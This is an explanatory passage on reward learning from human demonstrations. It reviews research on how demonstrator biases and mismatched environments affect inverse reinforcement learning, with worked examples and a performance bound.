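In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compare how a demonstrator's bias affects reward learning with how a wrong model of that bias affects it. They changed one part of the Bellman equation at a time to create simulated people who, for example, expected good outcomes too often, overestimated their control over events, or looked only a few steps ahead. They then scored the learner in 20 random environments by the probability it gave to the true reward out of 64 possible ones.

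When the learner knew the bias exactly, it often learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. With 30 recorded steps, every type of bias except one had this effect at some level of severity. The exception was a tendency to feel large gains and losses less than in proportion to their size.

Biases can help an observer infer the reward because they make behaviour depend more on it. In one grid, a rational person always takes a detour to the larger of two prizes, whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing. A person who looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller prize if it is worth anything, so an observer can tell from their behaviour whether it has value.

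The effect also appeared in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The learner typically gave the true reward a probability of about 50 percent when the driver planned three steps ahead, 44 percent for five steps, and 25 percent for seven, which is no better than guessing. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating tasks for a robot.

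The learner did much worse when it treated these biases as random error. It often did worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations, because it became confident in the wrong reward. In the grid, a short-sighted person heads for the smaller prize without considering the larger one, and the learner concludes that the two are worth nearly the same. The robot that assumed a clumsy coffee carrier had an expert's control made a similar mistake. In these tests, the learner's results differed between biases even when it modelled them correctly, but those differences were far smaller than the harm from using the wrong model.

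The learner could avoid most of this damage without a perfect model. It often did better than the standard model when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when it treated the person as short-sighted but confused a short planning distance with a low discount factor. Skalse and Abate's theorem rules out any guarantee for a wrong discount factor, but a roughly right discount factor was still useful when the learner had a small set of reasonable candidate rewards.

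All the people in these experiments were simulated, and the true reward was always among the candidates. Except in the driving simulation, the learner also planned exactly, unlike the neural network that Shah and colleagues used to try to learn people's biases. The results are therefore better evidence of what a good model of a bias could achieve than of what current methods achieve.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes avoiding an explicit model of the demonstrator. It trains a learner on tasks with known rewards to infer rewards directly from behaviour. The learner still depends on new demonstrators making mistakes similar to those in its training data.

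### Learning from someone in a different environment

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a related case, in which the demonstrator understands their own environment but the robot works in a different one.

Suppose a waiter carries glasses across a wet floor and breaks one in ten, however careful they are. The robot's floor is dry, so it never breaks a glass if it is careful. But a maximum-entropy learner tries to reach each state as often as the demonstrator did, including the state with a broken glass, so the robot has to be careless one time in ten. If an intact glass earns 1 at every later step, a broken one earns −1, and γ is 0.9, the robot collects 7.2 on average instead of 9.

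For rewards that depend only on the state, Viano and colleagues prove that the loss from such a mismatch is at most

γMD/(1 − γ)²

where M is the largest reward and D is the largest difference between the two environments, found by adding up the differences in the probabilities of all the next states. With M = 1, D = 0.02 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 1.8, while the total reward can range from −10 to 10. With γ = 0.99, the limit rises to 198, out of a possible range of 200. Small differences can therefore matter a great deal in long tasks.

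The remedy is to train the robot with an opponent that takes control with a fixed probability and makes the worst possible move. If the opponent takes over one time in ten, the opponent breaks as many glasses as the waiter did, so the robot can match the waiter's record by always being careful itself. When the opponent is removed after training, the robot breaks no glasses.

In grids where up to 20 percent of the demonstrator's steps were random, the standard method did worse as the mismatch grew, while the new method stayed closer to the performance of a robot that knew the true reward. When there was little mismatch, the new method sometimes did slightly worse because it was too cautious. The main comparison used the best of four opponent strengths, but in practice someone would have to choose the strength from a rough estimate of the mismatch. If the opponent is too weak, the robot still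 copies some of the demonstrator's failures.

The method suits chance failures by someone who understands the task. The puck player with a false belief about friction falls short every time, and occasional interference by an opponent can't account for that. The measure D doesn't suit such errors either. If a push always sends the puck 5 metres in one environment and 5.01 metres in the other, D is 2, its largest possible value, just as it would be if the distances were 5 and 10 metres.
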